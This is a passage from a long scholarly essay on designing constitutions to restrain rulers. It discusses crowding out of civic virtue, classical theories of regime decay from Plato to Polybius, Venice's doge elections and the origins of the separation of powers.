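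Hamilton also doubted that rulers would respect the ban, because Pennsylvania and Massachusetts had both needed to raise troops against insurrections. The Constitution did not include it. Vermeule notes that standing armies did not become a regular part of the federal government until after the Civil War, and takes this to suggest that the ban was unnecessary. The same history suggests that the ban might have done little harm before then, since Congress was mostly not doing what it would have forbidden. One country's experience isn't enough to show how dangerous a peacetime army would have been.

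Emergencies are harder, because a limit may fail just when a bad ruler could do the most damage. Some lawyers want courts to stop a president from using emergency powers that Congress has not clearly authorized. Vermeule replies that judges know how little they understand about security and fear the consequences of ruling against the executive, so in a crisis they tend to read clear authority into ambiguous statutes. The constitutional scholar Bruce Ackerman has proposed requiring Congress to approve emergency powers by increasingly large majorities as time passes. This limit is loosest at the start, when speed matters most, and doesn't depend on judges being willing to rule against the president.

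Vermeule thinks modern government faces a milder version of this problem all the time. The economy changes faster than a legislature can pass laws, so legislatures hand power to agencies and accept that the agencies will sometimes misuse it. The Regulatory Review's *The Administrative State and the Optimal Abuse of Power* (2014) therefore puts the best level of abuse higher today than in 1789. Private firms abuse power too. When the Federal Trade Commission pursued cement companies for fixing prices, the companies objected that the agency that had investigated them would also judge them. The Supreme Court let the case proceed in 1948, partly because no other agency could have heard the complaint. Vermeule sees this as accepting some risk of official bias to stop a private abuse.

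He doesn't measure how much abuse the extra discretion caused or how much good it did, and Elster doubts that anyone usually can. Elster thinks a few reforms are clearly improvements, but he also thinks nobody can say whether holding elections every three years is better than holding them every four. Vermeule answers that people can still make small changes that seem to help until they run out of information. He admits this might leave them with a tolerable constitution when a radically different one, perhaps with officials chosen by lot, would be much better.

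Most of this criticism applies to Brutus but not to Brennan and Buchanan, who already account for the costs of strict rules. They still leave open whether designers should lean towards caution to offset human bias, such as officials' tendency to underrate the danger of their own power. Vermeule objects that biases run in both directions, since a frightened public may overrate that danger. He seems right about the biases, but caution still has an advantage where abuse would be permanent, because a free people can repeal an overly strict limit more easily than the subjects of an entrenched tyrant can impose one. The advantage disappears if the limit leads to something equally permanent, such as conquest.

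### Knaves as guardians and authors

Limits need people to enforce them, and those people may also be knaves. Vermeule mentions arranging the guardians in a circle so that each one watches another, but he warns that this will produce conflict and delay.

The danger from a knavish guardian depends on his powers. Suppose the illustrative limit relies on an inspector who has a one in ten chance of being a knave. Under a bad ruler, a knavish inspector takes a bribe and looks away, so the limit prevents on average 45 per cent of the harm instead of 50. Under a good ruler, he extorts money and does harm of 50, which raises the expected loss from the limit from 10 to 15. The break-even chance of a bad ruler is still only about 3 per cent. If the inspector also commands armed men and can do harm of 1,000, the expected loss rises to 110 and the break-even chance to about 20 per cent. An auditor who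 can only publish a report is therefore a much safer guardian than a general, provided somebody acts on the report.

Farrant and Paganelli's *Are Two Knaves Better than One?* (2005) uses the problem of the guardians against Buchanan himself, comparing him with Hume and with Richard Musgrave, an economist who trusted government to correct market failures. Musgrave treated people in markets as self-interested and officials as largely public-spirited. By Buchanan's account, he once asked Musgrave whether he would muzzle a pet tiger in case it bit somebody, and Musgrave said no, because he might want the tiger to eat the grass. Buchanan insisted on assuming that people have the same motives in markets and in government, because otherwise an economist who compares the two is really comparing two kinds of people.

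Farrant and Paganelli reply that a muzzle works whatever the tiger wants, while a constitution works only if people apply it. Buchanan's collaborator Gordon Tullock had similarly argued that whatever enforces the rules is itself unbounded. Farrant and Paganelli conclude that Buchanan assumes knaves in everyday politics but implicitly relies on angels to write and enforce the constitution. As evidence they cite his hope, shared with Brennan, for a "new civic religion" of scepticism about politics. Hume, in their view, was the only one of the three to assume knaves at every level. The British constitution he admired grew out of centuries of bargaining between selfish parties and had no single author. He thought that anyone powerful enough to rebuild it alone would be an absolute monarch and, as Cromwell had shown, would never give up that power.

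The criticism of Buchanan is strong, but Farrant and Paganelli present Hume as more consistent than he was, since the constitution he described needed some honest members of the House of Commons. Hume's solution, a constitution that develops over centuries, is also of little use to people who have to write one now.

Selfish framers may be less of a problem than Farrant and Paganelli suggest. A politician who expects his rivals to govern about half the time has a selfish reason to limit whoever is in office, and that reason is stronger the less he knows about who will win. Enforcement is harder to explain by self-interest. Once he has won, he knows that the limit restrains him, and he would gain by breaking it unless others can punish him.

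## Whether distrustful rules make officials less trustworthy

A limit on rulers could backfire if living under it made them less trustworthy. Frey (1997), in *A Constitution for Knaves Crowds Out Civic Virtues*, argued that economists who write about constitutions had overlooked this danger. He thought that laws expressing distrust can destroy the goodwill of citizens and politicians towards the state. Incentives can also cause this effect, which is called crowding out. Frey wanted a constitution strict enough to deter exploitation that also conveyed trust.

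Frey, Stutzer and Benz (2001) directed the objection at worst-case design. Even if harm does grow faster than misconduct, a designer has to consider how strict rules affect the people who live under them. Samuel Bowles, another economist, developed the point in *The Moral Economy* (2016). He argued that Hume and his successors assumed virtue and incentives work separately and add together, so that a rule could give a selfish man a reason to behave and leave an honest man as honest as before. If they were wrong, rules made for knaves may make honest people less honest. One of Bowles's examples is the Boston fire department, which in December 2001 replaced unlimited paid sick leave with a limit of 15 days and docked the pay of anyone who exceeded it. About ten times as many firefighters called in sick on Christmas and New Year's Day as the year before. The holidays of one department are weak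 evidence, but firefighters are public servants, unlike the subjects of most of the research.

In the earlier illustration of worst-case design, a limit caused a loss of 10 under a good ruler and halved a harm of 1,000 under a bad one. If one ruler in ten is bad, the expected loss without the limit is 100. With the limit, the expected loss is 10 × (1 − *q*) + 500 × *q*, where *q* is the share of bad rulers, and it stays below 100 until *q* reaches about 18 per cent. The limit is therefore worth having unless crowding out nearly doubles the share of bad rulers. A limit that prevented 90 per cent of the harm would be worth having unless it made every ruler bad. But if only 3 rulers in 100 were bad initially, a rise to just over 4 would cancel the benefit of the original limit, so crowding out is most worrying for weak limits in well-governed states.

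### How a rule could make people worse

People can learn from a rule what the rule-makers think of them. Tena-Sánchez (2011), in *Exploring Mechanisms of Institutional Design wich Promote Compliance*, gives the example of workers who have done their jobs reasonably well until their employer imposes tough controls. Other people begin to see the workers as cheats, and the workers may start to behave that way. They may also infer that some colleagues were already cheating, so those who were honest because everyone else seemed to be lose a reason to comply.

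A rule can also lead people to weigh gains and losses where they once felt a duty. Someone tempted to steal a library book usually feels ashamed of the thought and doesn't estimate the chance of getting caught, but a large penalty or reward may prompt them to calculate. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, mention a Swiss study in which citizens were less willing to accept a nuclear waste site near their homes when they were offered compensation. A person who calculates will comply only when someone is watching. This matters a great deal for ministers, because nobody can check whether a minister read a report with an open mind.

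Finally, harsh rules may drive away people who wanted to serve. If severe penalties deter honest candidates more than dishonest ones, officials will be less honest on average, even if nobody's character changes.

### Late parents in Haifa and Asnières

The best-known evidence comes from ten private day-care centres in Haifa. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) counted late pick-ups for four weeks in 1998. Six of the centres, chosen at random, then began charging 10 shekels, a little under $3, for each child whose parent came more than ten minutes after the 4 p.m. closing time. After twelve weeks these centres dropped the fine without explanation, and the counting continued for four more weeks. The table shows the average number of late pick-ups per centre per week, calculated from the paper's figures.

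| | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Gneezy and Rustichini offered two main explanations and could not decide between them. The contract specified no penalty for lateness, so parents may have feared that repeated lateness would have serious consequences, such as losing the child's place. They learned from the fine that the worst outcome was a charge of 10 shekels. Alternatively, parents may have thought the teacher who stayed late was doing them a kindness that they shouldn't exploit. Once the centres charged for her time, they felt free to buy as much of it as they liked.

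Only the second explanation involves crowding out. If the first is right, the parents were no more virtuous before the fine than after it, and designers need only avoid announcing small penalties for serious offences. Under either explanation, it is worrying that lateness stayed high in the four weeks after the fine ended, although that is a short time. Repealing an overly strict limit on officials might likewise fail to restore their old habits.

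The French town of Asnières-sur-Seine got the opposite result. It began fining late parents at its 32 after-school centres in January 2013, and Deschamps and Pénin found that late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 a month in 2013. The town had included parents in the working group that planned the scheme, and it justified the fine by the trouble that lateness caused staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. Deschamps and Pénin credit all these features, but the town introduced them together, so nobody can tell which ones mattered. The threat of exclusion alone might explain the difference, if the Haifa parents had learned that they faced nothing worse than a small fine.

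In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues adapted the Haifa study into an online survey. Respondents expected to be late less often when there was a fine, and their moral view of lateness didn't shift as the price explanation predicts. This is only modest evidence against the original result, since people may be bad at predicting their own behavior.

### Control in the laboratory

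Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, tested the effect of distrust more directly. One player, the agent, had 120 points and could give any number of them to another player, the principal, who received double. Before the agent chose, the principal could require a small minimum or leave the agent free. A selfish agent would give nothing when free, so a principal who expected selfishness should always have set the minimum. Yet in a version with 72 agents, the agents gave 23 points on average when free and 17.5 when held to a minimum. Most of those who reacted badly said that they took the minimum as a sign of distrust. The loss to principals was statistically clear when the minimum was low, but not when it was relatively high.

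In *Hidden costs of control*, Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011) ran four repetitions of the low and medium versions with 476 students. They too found that control made some agents less generous, but usually not by enough to outweigh what the minimum gained from selfish ones. Among another 228 subjects, who received a flat fee whatever they chose, the lost generosity did outweigh the gain. This is a reason to be cautious about surveys that ask officials how they would react to a rule, because people may resent control more in theory than when their own money is at stake.

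Other attempts to repeat the experiment also failed to show that principals lose by imposing control, but some of these failures are weak evidence against the original result. One study found a loss of 5.3 points, almost the same as the original 5.5, but had only 30 agents in each group, too few to rule out chance. Kessler and Leider (2013), in *Finding the Cost of Control*, tried instead to find out when control backfires. Their subjects played a similar game 20 times, and could make a non-binding agreement beforehand that whoever became the agent would give 40 points, which left both players with 80. The principal could then impose control, which forced the agent to give at least 4.

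Imposing control left principals worse off only when four conditions held together: the players had a norm of generosity, the principal alone chose to impose the minimum and it bound only the agent, the minimum was too low to achieve much, and the agent did not impose control when playing as principal. When control required both players' consent, principals did better with it than without it.

Weak control may therefore be the main problem. In a related model by Bohnet, Frey and Huck, people keep contracts when enforcement is strong or weak but not when it is in between, and a laboratory experiment supported this prediction. A designer should worry most about a rule that is strict enough to offend people but too weak to make them behave. Even Frey, in a survey defending crowding out against sceptics, claimed only that it can outweigh the ordinary effect of incentives in specific cases.

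### Ministers are not parents or students

None of these studies tested people in government. In Kessler and Leider's game, an agent had six dollars' worth of points in each round, whereas a minister may control billions and is watched by rivals and journalists. The Haifa parents faced a new fine in the middle of the year, but a minister usually knows the rules before accepting the post. Falk and Kosfeld's agents knew that a particular person had just chosen to distrust them, whereas the framers of an old constitution can't have distrusted anyone now in office. These differences suggest that crowding out would be weaker among ministers. But the experiments lasted only an hour or so, and years of working under suspicion might do damage that a laboratory study would miss.

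In reply to the objection, the philosopher Brian Kogelmann argues in *In defense of knavish constitutions* that politics itself makes people into knaves, whatever the constitution, and that constitutions with constraints designed for knaves cultivate virtue better than those without them. The first claim resembles Acton's and doesn't settle much, since distrustful rules could still make people worse even if politics already corrupts them. The second, if true, would answer Frey directly. It seems plausible if strict procedures teach a new minister to keep her business and her office separate, but less plausible if she only learns what inspectors check.

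### Pettit's design for people who comply

In *Institutional Design and Rational Choice* (1996), the philosopher Philip Pettit proposed instead that institutions be designed first for people who are willing to comply but corruptible, and only then for knaves. As Tena-Sánchez explains it, the designer begins with screening. For example, letting the parties reject a juror with an interest in the case doesn't imply that the juror is dishonest, and it removes the need for a heavy penalty to keep the juror honest. The designer then adds sanctions that decent people will not find insulting, and reserves harsher ones for repeat offenders. Pettit took this last part from Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, who proposed that business regulators start with persuasion and, if a firm keeps offending, escalate step by step to revoking its licence.

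Pettit's approach fits much ordinary official conduct, in which offences are small and repeated and a regulator learns from each response. It is very poorly suited to a general planning a coup, because he needs to break the rules only once. Screening out conflicts of interest is also easier than screening out people of bad character, as Seneca's experience with Nero shows. The approach is therefore most useful for powers whose abuse can be noticed and corrected in time.

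### Asset declarations for ministers

A state might require every minister to declare her property, shares, debts and gifts on taking office and every year after, and have an auditor look for wealth that her salary can't explain. Frey could reasonably worry that some honest ministers might resent showing their families' finances to strangers, and that others might turn down the job. A minister who used to ask herself whether she should own shares in a company she regulates may now ask only whether she has declared them.

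But the rule will also put off people with something to hide. Suppose that 10 of 100 possible ministers are crooked. If the rule drives away 5 of them and 18 of the 90 honest ones, the crooked share falls from 10 per cent to about 6 per cent. If it drives away 2 crooked candidates and 36 honest ones, the share rises to about 13 per cent. The share falls only if the rule puts off a larger fraction of the crooked than of the honest, and experiments on late parents can't show whether it does.

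A small fixed fine would repeat the mistake made in Haifa, since a minister with a hidden fortune would willingly pay it. Under Pettit's approach, a minister who owns land beside a planned railway would pass the decision to a colleague, with no suggestion that she had done anything wrong. A minister who filed her declaration late would get a reminder, then a public notice, and eventually lose her post. But a thief who got a reminder would know to move the money, so an auditor who suspects serious concealment should be able to skip the early steps.

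### Rules for a person and rules for an office

A shop manager can count every till at closing time without accusing anyone, but a manager who counts only one cashier's till plainly suspects that cashier. Similarly, a declaration that every minister must file is less insulting than one that parliament demands from a single minister after a rumour. Rules that would make sense even for a saint, such as the ban on Regina's religious laws, don't imply that anyone is untrustworthy.

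Kessler and Leider's results give this distinction some support. In their experiment, control did no harm when both players had to agree to it. Similarly, many of the members of parliament who vote for a rule on ministers hope to become ministers themselves. The comparison is imperfect because the rule binds ministers and not the public. A general rule can also amount to an accusation, for instance if parliament passes it a week after a scandal and writes it so that it affects only one person.

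If an auditor finds that a minister has a secret bank account, investigating her matters more than sparing her feelings. Rules that apply to everyone in an office are meant for the much more common case in which nobody has any evidence against anyone. They lose much of their advantage if a prime minister can exempt the colleagues he trusts, because every minister without an exemption then knows that he doesn't trust her.

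## Mixed constitutions and the decay of regimes

One of the oldest ways to limit rulers is to keep any single person or class from holding all the power. A mixed constitution gives the one, the few and the many each a share, usually through a king or chief magistrate, a council of elders or nobles, and an assembly of citizens. Greek writers developed this idea along with a theory of how governments decay.

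### Plato's two views of rulers

In the *Republic*, Plato gave all power to a small class of guardians. They own no property and have no families of their own. They train for decades before the ablest, at fifty, take turns ruling. The other citizens have no way to remove a guardian who turns out badly. Plato relied on education and selection, yet still expected the city to decline. In book VIII the guardians eventually breed at the wrong season, and their inferior children neglect education. Power passes to men who love honour, then to the rich, then to the poor and finally to a tyrant.

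Plato trusted rulers much less in the *Laws*, a later dialogue (trans. R. G. Bury, 1926). Its main speaker is an unnamed Athenian, and scholars disagree about whether he speaks for Plato, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato*. The Athenian compares too much power in one soul to too much sail on a ship. He says that no one who is young and answers to nobody could hold the highest position on earth without becoming foolish and hated by his closest friends.

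His evidence is the early history of three Greek kingdoms, most of it legend. The founders of Argos and Messene relied on oaths to restrain their kings, but the kings broke the oaths and ruined both states. Sparta survived because it divided the kingship between two royal lines. This did not restrain the kings enough, so a lawgiver gave 28 elders a say equal to the kings' in the most important matters. When the kings still needed more restraint, the Spartans added the ephors, a board of magistrates whom they chose by a method close to a lottery.

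The Athenian soon extends his warning about young rulers to older and wiser ones. He tells a myth in which the god Cronos knew that no human being could control everything without becoming proud and unjust. Cronos therefore put spirits in charge of people, just as we put people, not oxen, in charge of oxen. No such spirits are available now, so Plato puts law in their place and makes magistrates its servants. In book IX the Athenian adds that even someone who fully understood the common good would come to prefer his own if he had absolute power. The Athenian says that a person who could resist this would need no laws, but he doubts that such people exist.

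Plato had not entirely given up on wise rulers. The *Laws* also claims that a good state arises most quickly when one person has both the greatest power and the greatest wisdom. He seems to have wanted an autocrat to found the state and laws to run it afterwards. He did not explain why the autocrat would step aside, and Hume, thinking of Cromwell, believed no such person would.

### Aristotle's six constitutions

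In the *Politics*, Aristotle classified constitutions by how many people rule and whose interest they serve. He called rule for the common good kingship, aristocracy or polity, depending on whether one, a few or many ruled. He called the corresponding forms in which rulers served themselves tyranny, oligarchy and democracy.

A designer can't do much with the second test alone, because it depends on how the rulers behave. By that test, Rome went from a kingship under Marcus Aurelius to a tyranny under Commodus without changing its rules. But Aristotle also defined oligarchy and democracy more by wealth than by numbers, as government by the rich and government by the poor, and a designer can adjust the balance between those groups. Oligarchies fined rich men who skipped jury service, while democracies paid poor men to attend. Aristotle suggested that a city could do both.

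Aristotle's main hope for a lasting constitution was a large middle class. He argued that people who grow up very rich never learn to obey and the very poor know only how to obey, so a city made up of both is a city of masters and slaves. People in the middle have enough property that they don't covet their neighbours' goods, but not so much that others plot against them. The rich and the poor, who would never trust each other, will also both trust the middle class to arbitrate. He thought a constitution would last if the middle class outnumbered the other two classes combined, or at least either one of them, so that it could tip the balance. He admitted that few Greek cities had such a class, and it is much harder for a founder to create one than to create new offices.

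Aristotle also rejected Plato's fixed order of decline. Syracuse had gone from tyranny straight to democracy, several Sicilian oligarchies had become tyrannies, and at Sicyon one tyranny had replaced another. Plato had not said what came after tyranny, and Aristotle remarked that it would have to turn back into the ideal city for the sequence to continue.

### The cycle in Polybius

In *The Histories* (Loeb Classical Library translation, 1923), Polybius described regimes as changing in a cycle that returns to its starting point. He wanted to explain how Rome had conquered nearly the whole known world in less than 53 years, and he thought a state's constitution was the main cause of its success or failure.

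Polybius's account starts after a flood or famine has killed almost everyone. The survivors herd together, and the strongest man leads them, as the strongest bull leads other cattle. People then see someone mistreat the parents who raised him, imagine their own children doing the same, and form an idea of duty. Once the leader rewards and punishes according to such ideas, his subjects obey because they approve of him. They will defend him even when he is old and weak. Polybius called this kingship, the first of six stages.

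| Stage | How the rulers behave | How it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Kingship | Kings live much like their subjects, and provide them with walls and land | Heirs succeed who have always been safe and well fed |
| Tyranny | The heirs insist on special dress, fine food and any sexual partner they want | The noblest subjects conspire, and the people join them |
| Aristocracy | The liberators put the common interest first | Their sons inherit power |
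| Oligarchy | The sons, who have never known misfortune or equality, turn to greed, drink and rape | The people kill or banish them |
| Democracy | Citizens who remember the oligarchs value equality and free speech | The founders' grandchildren take both for granted, and rich men buy support |
| Mob rule | The people live on gifts and follow a daring leader too poor to hold office | Massacre and plunder continue until a new master takes over |

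Heirs cause the decay at almost every stage. Plato had already made this point about Persia. While Cyrus the Great was away at war, attendants raised his sons, praising everything they did and letting nobody contradict them. One son, Cambyses, killed his brother and then lost the throne. Darius, who was not a king's son, restored the kingdom, but he gave Xerxes the same upbringing, with much the same result according to Plato.

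Polybius blamed the heirs' lack of experience. Their fathers had suffered under bad rulers or earned their subjects' trust, and the sons had done neither. But the switch from chosen to hereditary rulers could explain much of the decline even if the heirs' upbringing had not spoiled them. People chose the first kings for their judgement, and the children of exceptional people are usually closer to average. The contrast between Rome's adopted emperors and Commodus, an emperor's biological son, fits both explanations. Democracy is a better case for Polybius's explanation because the founders' grandchildren do not inherit an office, yet he still expected them to stop valuing an equality they had never lived without.

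Polybius presented the cycle of regimes as a law of nature. He said that an unprejudiced observer might misjudge the timing of a change but would seldom mistake a state's current stage or the form that would come next. This makes the theory very hard to refute, because anyone can say that a kingship that has lasted five hundred years will still fall eventually. He also set aside Athens and Thebes because, he said, they had not grown by "a normal process". Athens would have been an awkward case for the theory because Peisistratus, who became tyrant there in the sixth century BC, before the democracy, and like many Greek tyrants, took power himself instead of inheriting it from a good king.

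Polybius's cycle of regimes is false as a law. It may hold as a tendency wherever power passes by birth, but he did not count cases, and his examples are too few to show how strong the tendency is. The cycle is most useful as a warning. Polybius compared the vice of each constitution to rust in iron or woodworm in timber, which destroy the material even if nothing outside harms it. A designer can ask what kind of abuse each form tends to produce, and should not assume that the founders' grandchildren will behave as well as the founders did.

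### How Rome's three parts needed one another

Polybius's remedy was to combine all three good forms, so that each would keep the others from decaying. He thought that Lycurgus had planned such a constitution for Sparta and that the Romans had reached theirs through trial and error. The Roman constitution was so thoroughly mixed that even a Roman could not say whether the state was a monarchy, an aristocracy or a democracy. The two consuls, who held office for a year, looked like kings. They commanded the armies, chose the soldiers and could spend public money on campaign as they saw fit. The senate controlled the treasury and dealt with foreign embassies. The people elected magistrates, passed laws, judged capital cases and decided on war and peace.

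Each of them could also obstruct the others. A consul in the field depended on the senate for his army's grain, clothing and pay. When his year was over, the senate could replace him or extend his command, and it could refuse to fund his triumph, or victory parade. The people could reject his peace treaty, and he had to account to them when he left office. The senate needed the people's consent to investigate crimes punishable by death, and a single tribune could stop it from meeting. The people, in turn, had reasons to be careful with the senate. A great many of them had a stake in public contracts to repair buildings or to run mines and harbours, and the senate could give a contractor more time or release him from a failed job. Senators also judged most of the important civil cases.

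Private interest restrained the people here much as Crown patronage restrained the House of Commons in Hume's account. Contractors who fear offending the senate may keep the peace, but they are also less likely to expose a corrupt senator.

Polybius used a rough test to decide whether a state owed its success to its constitution. He attributed the rise of Thebes to two outstanding men, Epaminondas and Pelopidas, because the city declined when they died. He credited Rome's constitution because Rome lost a whole army to Hannibal at Cannae and still won the war. But he also credited many other things, including citizen soldiers and the funerals at which actors wore the masks of famous ancestors to inspire the young. He claimed that Greek officials could not be trusted with a single talent of public money even with ten clerks, ten seals and twenty witnesses, while Roman officials handled large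 sums honestly because they had sworn an oath. If he was right, checks on money did little without a fear of the gods. Polybius admired Rome and may have exaggerated, but the other causes he named make it harder to attribute Rome's success to its division of powers.

### Why the Roman mixture failed

Polybius expected Rome to decay. Carthage had also had kings, elders and a powerful people, and he thought it had lost to Rome partly because it was older and its people had already gained more power than the elders. A mixture could therefore delay decline but not prevent it. Once Rome had no serious rivals, he predicted, its citizens would live more extravagantly and compete more fiercely for office. Ambitious men would flatter the people, who would then demand most of the power for themselves. The result would be mob rule under the name of free democracy.

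Polybius may have written his apparent prediction of Rome's decline with hindsight. According to *Polybius on the Roman Constitution*, a 1943 article, the scholar Cuntz suggested in 1902 that Polybius added the passages about the decline after seeing the events of 133 BC. That year, the tribune Tiberius Gracchus proposed to give public land to the poor. When a fellow tribune vetoed the bill, Gracchus had the assembly remove him from office. A group of senators and their followers then clubbed Gracchus and some 300 of his supporters to death.

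Polybius was right about the luxury and the rivalry, but he blamed the people too much. Senators killed Tiberius Gracchus in 133 BC, and generals ended the republic. Polybius had described commanders as dependent on the senate, but that dependence broke down. In 107 BC Marius began enlisting men without property, who looked to their general for land when they were discharged. Conquest also made some generals rich enough to pay troops themselves, as Caesar did with plunder from Gaul. When the assembly transferred Sulla's command to Marius in 88 BC, Sulla marched his legions into Rome. By then, the consul's duty to account for his actions may have made matters worse. One ancient explanation for Caesar's invasion of Italy in 49 BC is that he feared prosecution if he gave up his command.

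Polybius had also said that the three parts of the constitution cooperated best when a foreign enemy threatened them all. Rome removed its most frightening enemy when it destroyed Carthage in 146 BC. Some Romans may have become worse people than their grandparents, but the constitution's decay did not require it, because the same ambition was much more dangerous in a man whose army no longer needed the senate.

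### Machiavelli's defence of disorder

Machiavelli borrowed the cycle from Polybius in the second chapter of the *Discourses*, but doubted that many states went through it more than once. He wrote that a state weakened by disorder usually falls to a better-governed neighbour first.

Machiavelli also disagreed with Polybius about what had kept Rome free. Polybius compared a balanced constitution to a well-trimmed boat, but Machiavelli thought Rome's liberty came from open conflict between the nobles and the people. When the people wanted a law, they shouted in the streets, shut their shops, left the city or refused to enlist. The nobles needed soldiers, so they gave way, which is how the people won the tribunes. Machiavelli wrote that critics complained about the noise and ignored its good results. By his count, in the more than 300 years between the fall of the Tarquins and the Gracchi, these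 quarrels sent no more than eight or ten citizens into exile and led to very few deaths. These figures deserve little trust, because he took this history largely from Livy, whose early books are partly legend.

Machiavelli considered whether Rome could have had liberty without the quarrels, as Sparta and Venice seemed to. Sparta kept foreigners out, and Venice did not use its common people in war. Rome armed its people and admitted newcomers, which made it powerful but also made unrest unavoidable. He preferred Rome's way because a small, peaceful state may be forced to expand and then collapse, as Venice did when it lost its mainland territories after a single battle in 1509.

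Machiavelli recognized that conflict did not always protect Rome's liberty. In a later chapter, he wrote that the struggle over land reform eventually destroyed the republic, although he thought the nobles' ambition would have destroyed it sooner if the people had never resisted. The earlier quarrels had ended in new laws and offices, but in the later ones each side turned to a champion with an army, the people to Marius and the nobles to Sulla. This suggests that open conflict is safe only while each side needs the other and neither can win by force.

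### How Venice chose a doge

Venetians liked to describe their republic as a mixed constitution. The doge, who held office for life, represented the one, the senate represented the few, and the Great Council represented the many, though only nobles could sit in it. Venetians worried most that one family would capture the office of doge and turn it into a monarchy. From 1268 until the republic fell in 1797, they elected the doge in ten rounds that alternated between lots and votes.

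*Electing the Doge of Venice* (Mowbray and Gollmann, 2007) and *How the Republic of Venice chose its Doge* (Molinari, 2018) analyse the procedure mathematically. The procedure's designers left no full explanation, so the last column of the table gives the likely purpose of each round.

| Round | What happened | What it helped to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lots picked 30 members of the Great Council | Bribery in advance, since nobody knew who the electors would be |
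| 2 | Lots reduced the 30 to 9 | An unfair draw, since 30 balls mix better in an urn than several hundred |
| 3 | The 9 elected 40, each with at least 7 votes | Selection by pure chance, and a bare majority taking every place |
| 4 | Lots reduced the 40 to 12 | The 9 handing control to chosen friends |
| 5 | The 12 elected 25, each with at least 9 votes | Small factions joining up to shut out the largest |
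| 6 | Lots reduced the 25 to 9 | Deals made in round 5 |
| 7 | The 9 elected 45, each with at least 7 votes | A lucky draw in round 6 giving a bare majority control |
| 8 | Lots reduced the 45 to 11 | Deals made in round 7 |
| 9 | The 11 elected 41, each with at least 9 votes | A tie, which had happened in 1229 with 40 electors |
| 10 | The 41 elected the doge with at least 25 votes | A doge with only a bare majority behind him |

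No family could have two members in the same group, and a nominee's relatives could not vote on him. Molinari (2020) adds that the Venetians sequestered the voters. Coggins and Perali (1998), in *64% Majority Rule in Ducal Venice*, argue that the threshold of 25 out of 41 also helped prevent voting cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Their argument depends on assumptions about how similar the voters' preferences were.

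Mowbray and Gollmann calculated how well the procedure resisted bribery, assuming a large electorate with two factions whose members never changed sides. In a simple majority vote, a briber who buys 55 per cent of the voters is certain to win. By their formula, he would have won in Venice only about 58 per cent of the time, and with 75 per cent of the voters about 88 per cent of the time. A faction with a quarter of the voters, which would always lose a simple vote, had about a 12 per cent chance, so bribing even a minority could succeed. The procedure also encouraged bargaining, since in a council of 480 a minority of 138 was more likely than not to force the larger faction to negotiate at some point.

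Mowbray and Gollmann found that the later rounds added little, since a version with seven rounds would have given almost the same results. They suggest that the extra ceremony reassured the nobles that everyone was taking the choice seriously and would accept the winner.

There were still ways to cheat. At first a nobleman drew the lots, and he could do so dishonestly. From 1328 a boy drew them instead. The boy was the first one a particular councillor saw after praying in St Mark's Basilica on election day, so a faction could have trained a boy and sent him to the right spot. In 1423 Francesco Foscari, who went on to be doge for 34 years, rose from 17 votes to 26 between two successive ballots of the final 41 electors. His opponents claimed that his supporters had pretended to back a hopeless candidate to draw others to Foscari, and had then switched together.

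In the mid-eleventh century, Venice stopped letting doges appoint a co-ruler, who was in effect the heir. This simple rule probably did more than the election procedure introduced in 1268 to prevent the spoiled heirs whom Polybius feared. Seven of the 43 doges before 1268 came from the previous doge's family, including six sons who succeeded their fathers, but none of these successions happened after the ban on co-rulers. Of the 75 doges elected under the new procedure, only two came from the previous doge's family, and both were brothers of their predecessors.

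The procedure for electing the doge did not reliably screen out bad candidates either. Marino Falier, elected in 1354, plotted within a year to make himself prince. The Council of Ten, a small committee of nobles responsible for state security, discovered the plot and had him beheaded. When selection failed, Venice had to rely on limits on the office. The procedure also did nothing for Venetians outside the nobility. Of the 75 doges, 70 came from families that already had a seat on the Great Council in 1297.

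Combining lots and votes did not guarantee the same result in other cities. In 1528, Genoa adopted an elaborate system meant to give 28 groups of nobles equal representation. Molinari's *Much ado about nothing* simulates the system using data on the nobility of the time, and finds it so heavily biased that it could not have brought harmony among the nobles.

### Whether anyone can share sovereignty

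The French lawyer Jean Bodin denied that mixed constitutions existed. In his *Six Books of the Commonwealth* (1576), written during France's wars of religion, he defined sovereignty as the absolute and perpetual power of a state, and said its first mark was the power to make laws for everyone without anyone else's consent. He argued that if king, nobles and people all had this power, no one would be left to obey. He concluded that Rome had really been a democracy, because the people had the final say, and that Venice was an aristocracy.

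Thomas Hobbes thought that attempting to share sovereignty was both confused and dangerous. He argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that divided powers destroy each other, and he blamed the English Civil War on the belief that king, Lords and Commons shared power. He also argued that any attempt to limit a sovereign leads to an infinite regress, because whoever can judge and punish the sovereign is the real sovereign, who would then have to be limited by someone else.

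Rome is good evidence against both of them. Hume observed in "Of Some Remarkable Customs" (1752) that it had two popular assemblies organized on different principles, and that each could pass binding laws without the other. In theory this should have led to chaos, yet the republic lasted for centuries. Bodin could answer that the Roman people were sovereign in both assemblies. But if he can always find a hidden sovereign in a mixed state that survives, his claim is only about how to use the word "sovereign", and it gives no reason to expect such a state to fail.

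Hobbes's regress also assumes that one person or body must have the last word on everything. But a consul could have the last word on the battlefield while the people had it on treaties. When bodies share power over the same question, disagreement usually means that nothing changes, which is often tolerable. If the senate and a tribune disagree about a law, the old law stays in force.

The objection is much stronger when a decision can't wait, especially a decision about who commands an army. In 1642 Charles I and Parliament each claimed control of the militia, and each soon had its own army. England nevertheless went back to government by king, Lords and Commons, the three bodies Hobbes had blamed. The Bill of Rights of 1689 barred the king from keeping a standing army in peacetime without Parliament's consent, and Parliament then usually authorized military discipline for only about a year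 at a time. The king still commanded the army, but unlike Caesar in Gaul, he could not maintain it for long without Parliament.

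## Separation of powers

Parliament's side executed Charles I in 1649, and the House of Commons then abolished both the monarchy and the House of Lords. The old mixed constitution, which divided power among social classes, had lost two of its three parts and could no longer protect anyone, so English writers looked for another way to stop one group from controlling everything. *Doctrine of the Separation of Powers* (Vile, 1998), a chapter of a book first published in 1967, traces the separation of powers as a coherent theory to these years. The theory divides power by the kind of work officials do, so a country with no king or nobles can adopt it.

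### Separate bodies, functions and persons

Vile calls the strict version of the theory the "pure doctrine". It has three elements:

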